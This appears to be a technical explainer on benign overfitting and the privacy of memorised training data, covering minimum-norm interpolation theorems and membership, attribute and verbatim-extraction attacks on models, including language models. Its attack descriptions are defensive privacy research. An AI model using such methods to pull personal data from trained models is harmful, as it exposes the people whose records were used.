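# Benign overfitting and whether memorised rare or noisy training examples can be extracted

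## What do interpolation, memorisation and extraction mean?

Benign overfitting occurs when a statistical or machine learning model fits every training example exactly, errors included, and still predicts new cases about as well as any model of its kind could. Textbooks long treated an exact fit to noisy data as the sign of a bad model, so most researchers on the subject have studied how the predictions can stay good. Benign overfitting also raises a privacy question, because a model that reproduces an error from its training data has kept some trace of the example that contained it. The people whose data was used may care whether an outsider can extract that trace.

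Suppose a hospital trains a program on ten thousand patient records to predict diagnoses from test results, and a clerk mistyped the diagnosis in one record. The trained program repeats the wrong diagnosis for that patient, but it is as accurate on new patients as it would have been without the error. Or suppose a company trains a chatbot on billions of web pages, one of which contains a private phone number that appears nowhere else. The chatbot scores the same on every test of ability as it would have without that page. What could someone get back by querying the program or the chatbot, and what would they need to know beforehand?

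### Examples, labels and noise

In the hospital case, a training example is one patient's record. It consists of an input, such as test results and age, and a label, which is the diagnosis the program should output. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs are close to the labels across the training set. A loss function measures how far an output is from its label. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a numerical label such as blood pressure, it is usually the squared difference. Label noise is the part of the labels that the inputs don't determine. It includes the clerk's slip, and also chance, if two patients with identical inputs can have different conditions.

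Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including noisy ones. Neural networks do this easily. In their literature survey *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) note that networks now considered small can fit large datasets with purely random labels.

Excess risk is how much worse a model predicts new cases than the best possible predictor of its kind. Suppose 5% of recorded diagnoses are wrong at random, in both the training records and new ones. Then even the best predictor disagrees with new records 5% of the time, and a model that disagrees 5.2% of the time has an excess risk of only 0.2 percentage points. If that model interpolates, its training error is zero, so its error is 5.2 percentage points higher on new records than on the training records. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) measures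 overfitting by this gap. Overfitting is benign when the model has fitted the noise, and so shows this gap, but its excess risk is still close to zero. This happens only under particular conditions, roughly when the data vary in a great many weak directions that can absorb the noise.

### What "memorisation" refers to

In its narrowest sense, memorisation concerns only the label. A model has memorised a label if it gives that label only because the example was in the training set. The test is to retrain the model without the example and see whether its answer changes. Vitaly Feldman turned this comparison into a formal score, which Usynin and colleagues adopt as their definition of memorisation. By this definition, an interpolator fits all of its labels but memorises only some of them. The mistyped diagnosis is memorised, because without that record the program would have given the right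 one. Most of the other 9,999 labels probably are not, because the general pattern predicts them anyway.

A model can store a patient's diagnosis without storing the rest of the patient's file. Example memorisation is the stronger condition in which the trained model holds information about the whole example, including the test results. A nearest-neighbour classifier meets this condition because it keeps the complete training set and looks up the closest record for each query. At the other extreme, a model could store a short scrambled fingerprint of each training input next to its label, and apply a general rule to every input whose fingerprint is not on the list. It would interpolate perfectly, but someone who inspected it could not reconstruct a brain scan from the stored fingerprint. They could still recover a phone number by fingerprinting every possible number until one matched. A perfect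 fit to the labels does not show where a real network lies between these extremes.

For language models, "memorisation" usually refers to text. These models produce passages by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, starts from a model's ability to reproduce specific training sequences in a suitable context. The common test splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it produces the second part exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the usual length of each part as 50 tokens. This is a strict test. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a fact without memorising verbatim any document that contained it, so a model that can't recite a biography may still have learned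 most of the facts in it.

Extraction means getting a generative model to output a memorised training sequence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) defines memorisation more broadly, as whatever one can reconstruct by examining the model, whether through prompts or other means. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) define memorisation as the model giving a training sequence unusually high probability, and they note that a model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably makes it output.

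The opposite mistake is to count everything a model can produce as memorised. A capable chatbot will repeat a sentence on request whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Another method searches for short prompts that make a model produce a given text. It works on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and colleagues also used it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. They propose comparing scores for training text with scores for similar text the model never saw. Only a score above that baseline is evidence of memorisation.

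Older papers also used "memorisation" to mean overfitting. Usynin and colleagues reject this usage, partly because an average over the whole dataset cannot identify which examples the model has memorised. The current senses can also conflict when applied to the same data. If a passage occurs a thousand times in the training set, removing one copy and retraining changes almost nothing, so by the train-again test the model has hardly memorised that copy. However, the model may still reproduce the passage word for word.

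### What an attacker starts with

In this field, an "attacker" is anyone who tries to learn about the training data through the model, including an auditor. With query access, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of an online service. The service may return a confidence figure for every possible label or only its top answer, and its operator may limit the number of queries. With parameter access, the attacker has the model itself and can inspect every number in it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, as does anyone who takes apart an app that runs a model on the phone.

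The two kinds of access are usually called black-box and white-box, but "white-box" has no settled meaning. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, use it for full access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also includes knowledge of the training data, so it classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as grey-box. It is clearer to say whether an attacker can only query the model or also has its parameters.

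An attacker's background knowledge is separate from their access to the model. Many attacks assume the attacker has data resembling the training set and uses it to train practice models. The most cautious analyses assume the attacker already has every training example but one. An attack that needs this much knowledge can still be a good test of a defence, but it is a poor guide to what a stranger on the internet could do.

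### The leaks, from mild to severe

The order below roughly follows how much of the original data reaches someone who did not have it, though it can easily reverse for a particular person.

Extraction can mean recovering a label when the input is known. For example, an attacker may have a patient's test results and know that the record was in the training set, but not know the diagnosis. One query to an interpolator returns the recorded diagnosis. If anyone would have predicted that diagnosis from the results, the attacker learns no more than a good model trained on other patients would have revealed. A surprising or mistaken diagnosis could only have come from that record. An attacker who is unsure whether the record was in the training set cannot tell whether the model's answer came from that record or was predicted from other patients' data.

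In **membership inference**, the attacker has the complete record, including its label, and wants to decide whether it was in the training set. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model. The simplest attack compares the model's answer with the record's label and guesses "member" when the two agree closely, because training lowered the loss on members in particular. Yeom and colleagues assumed that the attacker also knows the size of the training set and the population it came from. They proved that overfitting, meaning the drop in performance from training examples to new ones, is sufficient but not necessary for such an attack to beat guessing. The attacker gets only a yes or no answer, but that can matter. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis.

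In **attribute inference**, the attacker has part of a record, typically everything except one sensitive field, and knows how common each value of that field is. They query the model once for each possible value and choose the one that best fits the known label, after allowing for how common it is. Yeom and colleagues cite work in which an attacker who had part of a person's medical record inferred the person's genotype. A correct guess does not prove that the model leaked training data, because it may have learned how genotype and treatment are related in general. Yeom and colleagues therefore count only how much more often the attack succeeds on people in the training set than on people outside it. Any attack that succeeds by this measure can also be turned into a membership attack, but they found no such result in the other direction, which is some reason to think attribute inference is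 harder.

Reconstruction means recovering training inputs that the attacker did not have, and it usually requires the attacker to start with much more information. NIST describes an attack by Balle and colleagues that assumes the attacker has all the other training examples, and one by Haim and colleagues that works from the parameters of a binary classifier. Model inversion, an older family of attacks, is easy to confuse with these, but it produces an image typical of a class, similar in content to the training images, without recovering any particular one.

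**Verbatim extraction** needs a generative model, and an attacker may only need to query it. Salem and colleagues separate untargeted attacks, in which the attacker takes whatever training text comes out, from targeted attacks, which seek text of a known form. In one targeted test, researchers plant a sentence such as "the PIN is" followed by four random digits, then measure how far the trained model narrows down the digits. Prior knowledge still helps, and the split-passage test assumes an attacker who already has half the text, because it supplies the true opening. An untargeted attacker has to tell recited text from invented text, and membership inference can help with that. Successful extraction returns training data word for word to a person who may have had only an account with the service.

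### Why "harmless" is ambiguous

When statisticians call overfitting harmless, they are referring to excess risk, which is an average over new cases. That average may not include any of the training inputs. If the hospital's test results are so detailed that no new patient ever exactly matches an old one, the program's answers on all ten thousand training records could be changed arbitrarily without affecting its excess risk. Low excess risk therefore does not limit what a model's answers on its training records can reveal.

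Yeom and colleagues prove a similar result for membership, meaning whether an example was in the training data. They start from a stable training method, one whose models change little on average when a single example changes. They alter it so that the finished model answers certain special queries, computed from the training inputs with a key, in a pattern that confirms membership. Anyone with the key can identify members almost without error. The model behaves nearly as before on ordinary inputs, and the deep image networks they trained this way lost very little accuracy. The construction is contrived, since it needs a trainer who colludes with the attacker, and it doesn't show how much ordinary training leaks. But it does show that good predictions alone don't guarantee that the training data is safe.

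Averages can also mislead when measuring attacks. Salem and colleagues note that a membership attack can be right about 50% of the time across everyone, no better than chance, and still do well against particular people. An attacker who can choose a target would pick someone unusual, because the model is unlikely to get that person's label right unless it trained on their record. The clearest case is a singleton, the only training example from its subpopulation. The hospital can't simply discard every record its program had to memorise, because, according to Usynin and colleagues, a mislabelled record is statistically indistinguishable at training time from a useful record of a rare group.

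Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...*, describes a man who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October after Gemini and ChatGPT mistakenly gave his number to customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on Eileen Guo's reporting for *MIT Technology Review*, mentions a software developer in Israel who started getting customer-service calls because of Gemini. A few errors like these can matter a lot to the person affected without changing the model's average accuracy measurably. It is unclear whether these cases are extraction. Gizmodo presents the use of personal data in training as an assumption, and a chatbot can also produce a working number by reading a web page during the conversation or by making up digits that happen to belong to somebody. Telling these apart would require checking whether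 the number was in the training data and whether the model, without access to web pages, gives it a higher probability than comparable numbers it never saw.

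## How can a model fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well?

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which benign overfitting occurs, and the one where its conditions are best understood. Each input $x$ is a list of $p$ numbers, and the label is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, $y = x^\top\theta^* + \varepsilon$. The vector $\theta^*$ holds the best possible parameters, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs of the $n$ training examples form the rows of a matrix $X$, and their labels form a vector $y$. A parameter vector $\theta$ interpolates if $X\theta = y$. When $p$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many vectors interpolate, and some of them predict new cases arbitrarily badly, so how well the model predicts depends on which one the training method picks.

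### The shortest exact fit

The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest vector that fits. To find it, split any candidate $\theta$ into a combination of the training inputs and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder has no effect on any training prediction, but by Pythagoras it makes $\theta$ longer. So the shortest fit has no remainder, and must have the form $\theta = X^\top a$, where $a$ is a list of $n$ weights, one per example. Putting this into $X\theta = y$ gives $XX^\top a = y$, and hence

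$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

The $n$-by-$n$ matrix $XX^\top$ contains the inner products between training inputs. It has an inverse as long as no training input is a linear combination of the others. Gradient descent, which trains a model in small steps that reduce the loss, reaches the same vector if it starts from zero, because every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs.

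Substituting $y = X\theta^* + \varepsilon$ separates the signal from the noise:

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}X\theta^* + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon.$$

The $\theta^*$ term is the part of the true signal that the training inputs span, and the interpolator loses the rest. The $\varepsilon$ term contains all of the noise, since multiplying it by $X$ gives back $\varepsilon$ exactly. Excess risk therefore comes from the lost signal and the noise term's effect on predictions at new inputs.

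### Where the noise goes

Suppose there are 100 training examples whose inputs vary independently in 5 strong directions, each with variance 1, and 10,000 weak directions, each with variance 0.001. The true signal lies in the strong directions. Each weak direction is negligible alone, but their variances add up to 10, compared with 5 for the strong directions.

The weak part of each input has an inner product with itself of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. Its inner product with the weak part of a different input is a sum of 10,000 terms of random sign, each around 0.001 in size, which mostly cancel and leave about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. The weak parts of different inputs are therefore nearly at right angles, so each training example has something close to its own direction.

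Suppose one label is too high by 1. The interpolator can fit this error by adding about a tenth of that example's weak part to its parameters. This raises the prediction at the example's own input by 10/10 = 1, the whole error, but changes the prediction at a fresh input by only about 0.1/10 = 0.01.

The error also shifts the five strong coefficients, because fitting the labels exactly doesn't separate signal from noise in those directions. With 100 examples, an error of 1 in one label moves each strong coefficient by about 0.01. Together, these five shifts change the prediction at a fresh input by about √5 × 0.01 = 0.022, roughly twice the change from the weak directions. The combined effect of the strong and weak directions is about 1/40 of the label's error.

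The errors in the 100 training labels are independent, so their squared effects on a prediction add up. The weak directions contribute 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 of the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the strong ones contribute 100 × 0.022² ≈ 0.05. The label noise therefore raises the squared error on new cases by only about 6% of $\sigma^2$, even though the model fits that noise exactly on the training data.

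### The theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this kind of accounting into a theorem about arbitrary variances. List the variances of the data along its principal directions from largest to smallest, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and set aside the $k$ largest. Write $S_k$ for the sum of the remaining variances and $Q_k$ for the sum of their squares. Two effective ranks describe the remaining directions:

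$$r_k = \frac{S_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{S_k^2}{Q_k}.$$

Both ranks count how many directions have comparable variance. If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If one direction has variance 1 and ten others have variance 0.1, then $r_0$ is 2 and $R_0$ is about 3.6, although there are eleven directions. The two ranks always satisfy $r_k \le R_k \le r_k^2$. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) explains that when the effective rank is large, the small variances are roughly equal and the cost of overfitting spreads evenly over many directions.

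The split index $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant greater than 1. It marks off the directions the model estimates from those that only absorb noise. In the example, $r_0$ is 15 and $r_4$ is 11, both far below 100. Once all five strong directions are set aside, $r_5$ jumps to 10,000, and $R_5$ is also 10,000. So $k^* = 5$, provided $b$ is no more than 100. (The theorem guarantees that a suitable $b$ exists, without giving its value.)

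If $k^*$ is at least a certain fraction of $n$, the average excess risk is at least a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$, and overfitting is not benign. Otherwise the average excess risk satisfies

$$\text{excess risk} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

and, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{excess risk} \;\le\; c\,\|\theta^*\|^2\lambda_1 \max\left\{\sqrt{\tfrac{r_0}{n}},\, \tfrac{r_0}{n},\, \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right\} + c\ln(1/\delta)\,\sigma_y^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

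Here $c$ is another constant, and $\sigma_y^2$ limits how often the noise takes extreme values. For Gaussian noise, $\sigma_y^2 = \sigma^2$. The theorem assumes that the inputs are linear combinations of independent components without heavy tails.

The bracket in both bounds is the variance term. Its $k^*/n$ part is the error from estimating $k^*$ coefficients from $n$ examples, which occurs in any regression. The $n/R_{k^*}$ part is the error from interpolating, which spreads the noise in $n$ labels over $R_{k^*}$ directions. In the example, these parts are 5/100 = 0.05 and 100/10,000 = 0.01, the same figures as before. The upper bound's remaining term, with $\|\theta^*\|^2$, limits the error in recovering the signal, and it is small when the total variance of the data is small compared with $n$.

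Because of the constants $b$ and $c$, the theorem gives the excess risk only up to a constant factor. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) gets sharper figures for a closely related problem by using an approximation from statistical physics, which isn't fully rigorous but agrees closely with simulations. The approximation uses the number $\kappa$ for which the fractions $L_i = \lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \kappa)$ add up to $n$. Each $L_i$ is the share of the signal in direction $i$ that the model learns, and the noise adds $\sigma^2 \sum L_i^2 / (n - \sum L_i^2)$ to the excess risk. In the example, $\kappa$ is about 0.104, which makes $L_i$ about 0.906 in each strong direction and 0.0095 in each weak one. The noise then adds 0.043$\sigma^2$ through the strong directions and 0.010$\sigma^2$ through the weak ones, or 0.053$\sigma^2$ in total. Noise in one label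 changes the prediction at a fresh input by about 1/44 of the noise's size overall, and by about 1/100 through the weak directions alone.

### What happens to the signal

The figure of 0.906 also means that the interpolator shrinks the true signal by about 9%. This happens because the weak directions add about 10 to each diagonal entry of $XX^\top$ and almost nothing elsewhere. Ridge regression, an older method that keeps coefficients small to avoid overfitting, also adds a constant to the diagonal. With 100 examples and an effective penalty of 10, it multiplies each strong coefficient by about 100/(100 + 10), or 0.91. Conversely, *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) uses a condition for benign overfitting that adds any deliberate ridge penalty to the total variance of the weak directions.

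Interpolation can work largely because the model can fit the noise in the weak directions, which also regularise the part of the model that matters for prediction.

But shrinking the coefficients by 9% also raises the squared error by about 0.9% of the signal's variance. If the signal's variance is more than about six times the noise variance, this adds more error than all of the overfitted noise. If the signal were in the weak directions, the model would learn only about 1% of it. Later work sharpened the theorem's treatment of signal error. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) gave new bounds on this error and covered every level of ridge penalty. For Gaussian data, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that only the variance of the weak directions needs to be small compared with $n$. This replaces 15 with 10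 in the example, but the improvement is large when a few directions have enormous variance.

### Which data qualify

Together, the conditions require the variances to fall off slowly enough to leave the many weak directions of similar variance needed to hide the noise, but quickly enough to keep the total variance small, which is needed to preserve the signal.

If the data have infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, hardly any rate of decay in the variances makes overfitting benign. Suppose the $i$-th variance is $i^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha \le 1$ the total is infinite. For $\alpha > 1$, the variances beyond the $k$-th sum to about $k^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$, so $r_k$ is about $k/(\alpha-1)$. It therefore reaches $bn$ when $k^*$ is about $(\alpha-1)bn$, and $k^*/n$ stays near $(\alpha-1)b$ as $n$ grows. So no power law is benign, not even $i^{-1.01}$. Bartlett and colleagues proved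 that, for the finer family $i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1, where the variances fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. Even then the variance term shrinks only about as fast as $1/\ln n$, so going from a thousand examples to a million roughly halves it.

Benign overfitting is much easier to get in a finite space whose dimension grows with the sample. Bartlett and colleagues take variances that decay exponentially and add the same small variance to every direction. Overfitting is then benign if and only if the number of directions grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance grows more slowly than $n$, without being exponentially small compared with it. The running example fits this pattern, with 10,000 directions and a total added variance of about 10 for 100 examples.

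A large number of parameters isn't enough. Suppose there were 200 weak directions instead of 10,000, each with variance 0.05. Their total variance would still be 10, and there would still be twice as many parameters as examples. But $n/R_5$ would rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and by the sharper approximation the error due to the noise would be 0.99$\sigma^2$, nearly twenty times what it was. With so few weak directions, the training inputs overlap, so no example has directions of its own in which the model can fit its noise.

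### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues argue that many real interpolating methods, including neural networks, are neither benign nor disastrous. They classify learning methods by how the excess risk behaves as the training set grows without limit. The right-hand column of the table gives their results for kernel regression without a ridge penalty. Kernel regression is linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features computed from the input, so the same list of variances describes it.

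| Class | Excess risk as $n$ grows | Variances that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Falls to zero | Just summable, such as $1/(i \ln^2 i)$ |
| Tempered | Settles at a positive, finite value | Power laws $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$ |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit, or in classification ends at random guessing | $i^{-\ln i}$ or faster |

For power laws, the excess risk tends to $(\alpha - 1)\sigma^2$, which is a tenth of the noise variance when $\alpha$ is 1.1 and all of it when $\alpha$ is 2. The Laplace kernel, a common choice, has $\alpha = (d+1)/d$ for inputs of dimension $d$, so its excess risk is about $\sigma^2/d$. It is tempered in any fixed dimension but gets closer to benign as the dimension rises. A standard approximation to very wide neural networks has variances that fall off at the same rate. The Gaussian kernel, which is smoother, is catastrophic. The simplest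 tempered method copies the label of the nearest training example. Each new prediction then includes the noise in that label, so the excess risk tends to $\sigma^2$.

These results are consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues and recover its narrow condition for infinite dimension. The main difference is that much of the literature on benign overfitting lets the dimension grow with the sample, whereas Mallinar and colleagues hold the task fixed and collect more data, which is closer to what practitioners do.

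They also trained neural networks to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after flipping some of the training labels at random. The networks fitted every label, but their test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and with more training data it levelled off above zero. In a simpler test, the correct answer was the same for every input, and networks that fitted every label still failed to learn it once a few labels were wrong. Networks whose training was stopped early came close to the best possible error, but they had not fitted the noise, so this isn't benign overfitting in the sense used here. When the researchers followed a single network through training, its test error was nearly optimal early on and then worsened as the network began to fit the noise.

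The datasets were of moderate size at most, and the paper leaves open whether networks overfit benignly on other tasks. On this evidence, "tempered" describes an interpolating network better than "benign". In all three classes, an interpolator reproduces every training label exactly, including its noise. The classes differ only in how much that noise affects predictions at other inputs. Whether language models interpolate is a separate question.

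### Other norms and other data

So far the "shortest" parameter vector has meant the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which is what gradient descent finds. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that newer training algorithms such as Adam and Muon favour solutions that are small by other measures. The usual family of measures is the $\ell_p$ norms, $(\sum_j |\theta_j|^p)^{1/p}$. The norm is the Euclidean length for $p = 2$ and the sum of absolute values for $p = 1$. As $p$ goes to infinity, it approaches the size of the largest coefficient, which Adam is known to minimise in some settings.

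Until recently nearly all results for other norms, including a general one by Koehler and colleagues, required Gaussian inputs. For the Euclidean norm, Shang (2021), in *Benign overfitting without concentration*, had already given a sufficient condition that allows heavy-tailed inputs. In 2026 several papers moved past Gaussian data for other norms too. Kur and Bizeul, in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026), treated $p$ between 1 and 2 for inputs that have equal variance in every direction and are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. Barzilai and Shamir allow unequal variances and every $p$ above 1, if the inputs have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. With $k$ strong directions, $m$ weak ones of variance $s^2$, and $q$ defined by $1/p + 1/q = 1$, overfitting is benign when $k$ is much smaller than $n$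 and

$$s^2\, m^{2/q}\, k^{\max(2/p-1,\,0)} \;\ll\; n \;\ll\; m^{\min(2/q,\,1)}.$$

The left inequality keeps the weak directions from absorbing the signal, and the right one spreads the noise thinly across them. For the Euclidean norm, the running example gives 10 ≪ 100 ≪ 10,000, so both hold easily. For the largest-coefficient norm, the left side becomes 0.001 × 10,000² = 100,000, a thousand times the 100 it should be well below. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so this failure alone doesn't show that the model predicts badly. The model does predict badly here, because when only the largest coefficient counts, it can use 10,000 tiny coefficients while barely increasing the norm, and the weak directions absorb most of the signal along with the noise. Two training algorithms could therefore fit the same data perfectly and differ greatly on new cases.

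At $p = 1$, the excess risk depends on the shape of the data's distribution as well as its variances. For Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all $d$ directions and a sufficiently sparse signal, it is about $\sigma^2/\ln(d/n)$, which falls to zero very slowly. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, derive this rate in a new way and bound how far the interpolator shrinks the signal for a wider class of norms. Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian inputs with scaled coin flips and show that, with probability at least 1/5, the excess risk is at least $\sigma^2 \ln(n)/9$, which grows with more data, although overfitting would be benign for Gaussian inputs with the same variances. This happens because, with enough coin-flip directions, every possible pattern of signs appears, and the interpolator chooses its strong coefficients to minimise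 the largest training error instead of the average, so one extreme label can distort them. The construction requires more than $2n \cdot 2^n$ directions, about $10^{32}$ for 100 examples, so the result matters more for proofs than for real datasets.

Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) weaken the assumptions further in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*. For norms strictly between the two extremes, they need only a limited number of finite moments, so both inputs and noise can have fairly heavy tails. In the Euclidean case, the noise needs a finite fourth moment and the inputs need slightly more than four finite moments. The signal must also line up with the strong directions, so that the part of it in the weak directions contributes almost nothing to the labels. Knowing the variances alone is not enough to check this condition.

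Together these papers show that benign overfitting can also occur with non-Gaussian data and with norms other than the Euclidean norm, but they are still about linear models. Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't directly cover even the linear approximation to very wide networks, because the features in that approximation are not built from independent components.

### An average over fresh inputs

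The excess risk in all of these results is an average over fresh inputs. As with the hospital's records, the model's answers at the 100 training inputs of the running example don't count towards this average, although they reproduce the noise in full. The theorem relates the average to the variances of the data, the number of examples, the true parameters and the noise. It doesn't cover an attacker who already has a training input and queries the model for its label, or one who has $\hat\theta$.

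## Does a benign interpolator reveal labels or membership?

An interpolator, benign or not, reveals the label of any training example whose input the attacker can supply. Suppose the label is a blood pressure reading whose noise has a standard deviation of 10 units. Even the best possible predictor would typically miss a patient's recorded reading by about 10 units, but one query to the interpolator returns it exactly. The attacker needs the whole input, though, which is 10,005 numbers in the previous section's running example.

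### Zero loss as a sign of membership

An attacker who also has the label can test for membership by checking whether the model's prediction matches it. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) point out that this attack is perfect against an interpolator in their regression setting. Because the noise is continuous, the prediction for someone outside the training set has zero probability of matching their label exactly, so every exact match is a member. In *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) prove more generally that, for linear and non-linear regression, attacks based on the loss become almost perfect once the training loss is small.

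Rounding weakens the attack only slightly. If clinics record blood pressure in whole units, even an excellent prediction matches a non-member's reading by chance about 4% of the time. Such attacks are usually scored by membership advantage, the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. This attack flags every member and about 4% of non-members, so it scores about 0.96.

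Yes-or-no labels leak much less on average. In the hospital program from the first section, 5% of diagnoses are wrong at random, and the model's predictions differ from the recorded diagnoses in 5.2% of new records. Its predictions match the diagnoses of all members and 94.8% of non-members, so the attack's advantage is only 0.052. For any interpolator, this advantage equals the test error.

The average is misleading for patients whose diagnosis was wrong. An excess risk of 0.2 percentage points means that the model's prediction differs from the best predictor's on about 0.2% of new inputs. The model would therefore match a wrong diagnosis about 0.2% of the time for patients outside the training set, but it matches every wrong diagnosis in the training set. Among patients with a wrong diagnosis, the advantage is about 0.998, and lowering the excess risk would raise it further.

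### Attackers who do not have the label

Tan and colleagues analyse a weaker attacker, who has the input $x_0$ but not its label. This attacker sees the model's answer but not its parameters, and knows the number of training examples, the training algorithm and the distribution of the data. The case is realistic, since people often train a model because the true answer is hard to get.

In their setting the inputs are Gaussian, with variance 1 in each of $D$ independent directions. The true parameters are random, with a squared length of about 1, and the model is the minimum-norm interpolator on the first $p$ directions. For a given $x_0$, the model's answer varies with the random parameters, noise and other training examples. It follows a bell curve centred on zero whether or not $x_0$ was in the training set, but the width of the curve differs. As $n$, $p$ and $D$ grow together, with $p/n$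 approaching a constant above 1, the variances for a member and a non-member are

$$\sigma_1^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{\|x_0\|^2}{D}, \qquad \sigma_0^2 = \frac{n}{p}\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{1+\sigma^2-p/D}{p-n-1}\right)\|x_{0,p}\|^2,$$

where $x_{0,p}$ is the part of $x_0$ that the model uses. The member's variance is the variance of the label itself, signal plus noise, because the model returns the label. The non-member's variance shrinks as $p$ grows, because a fresh input has less and less in common with the training inputs.

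The best possible attack is a likelihood-ratio test, which guesses "member" if the answer is more probable under the member's curve than under the non-member's. When the member's curve is the wider of the two, it is the higher one far from zero. The test therefore only has to check whether the answer is farther from zero than the points where the curves cross, at $\pm\alpha$:

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{\sigma_0^2\,\sigma_1^2\,\ln(\sigma_1^2/\sigma_0^2)}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2}, \qquad \text{advantage} = 2\,\Phi(-\alpha/\sigma_1) - 2\,\Phi(-\alpha/\sigma_0).$$

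Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so the two terms are the shares of members and of non-members that the test flags. The theorem averages the advantage over $x_0$.

For $n = 100$, $p = D = 3{,}000$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and an input of typical length, the member's variance is 2, the non-member's is about 0.068, and the threshold $\alpha$ is 0.49. The test flags 73% of members and 6% of non-members, so its advantage is about 0.67. In simulations with the same $n$, $D$ and noise, Tan and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the measured advantage.

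This interpolator predicts poorly, though. Its expected squared error on new cases is 2.00, the same as for a model that always predicts zero, while the best possible error is 1. In the terms of Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, it has plenty of directions to absorb the noise, but the total variance of the data is 3,000, far more than the 100 examples, so the signal is lost too. As $p$ and $D$ grow much larger than $n$, the advantage tends to 1 and the model learns less and less of the signal. The theorem therefore doesn't by itself show that a benign interpolator leaks membership.

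### The same test on a benign example

The running example, with its 5 strong directions and 10,000 weak ones, is benign. Let the noise variance be 1, and suppose the attacker knows the clean target $x^\top\theta^*$, which is the label without its noise, and subtracts it from the model's output. For a member, the difference is the label noise, with variance 1. For a non-member, it is the model's error at a fresh input, with variance about 0.06, as in the previous section, if we ignore the slight shrinkage of the signal. The threshold is now 0.42, and the test flags 67% of members and 8% of non-members, an advantage of about 0.59.

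A model that predicts better leaks more to this attacker. If the variance at fresh inputs fell from 0.06 to 0.001, the attacker's advantage would rise to 0.93, and it tends to 1 as the overfitting becomes perfectly benign. Tan and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for deep networks and many other models. A model that fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well has to reproduce the noise at training inputs and suppress it everywhere else, and an attacker can detect that difference.

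Few attackers know the clean target, but some can estimate it. Suppose an attacker trains a reference model of the same kind on 100 other labelled examples from the same population. If they subtract its prediction instead of the clean target, its errors add 0.06 to both variances and the advantage falls to 0.48. An attacker with no labelled data has only the raw answer. The signal in that answer varies from input to input for members and non-members alike, which hides most of the difference between the two groups. The table gives approximate figures for a typical input, with a signal variance of 1.

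| What the attacker has besides the input | Variance for members | Variance for non-members | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of the data | 2 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| A reference model trained on 100 other examples | 1.06 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| The clean target | 1 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| The recorded label | 0 | 1.06 | 1 |

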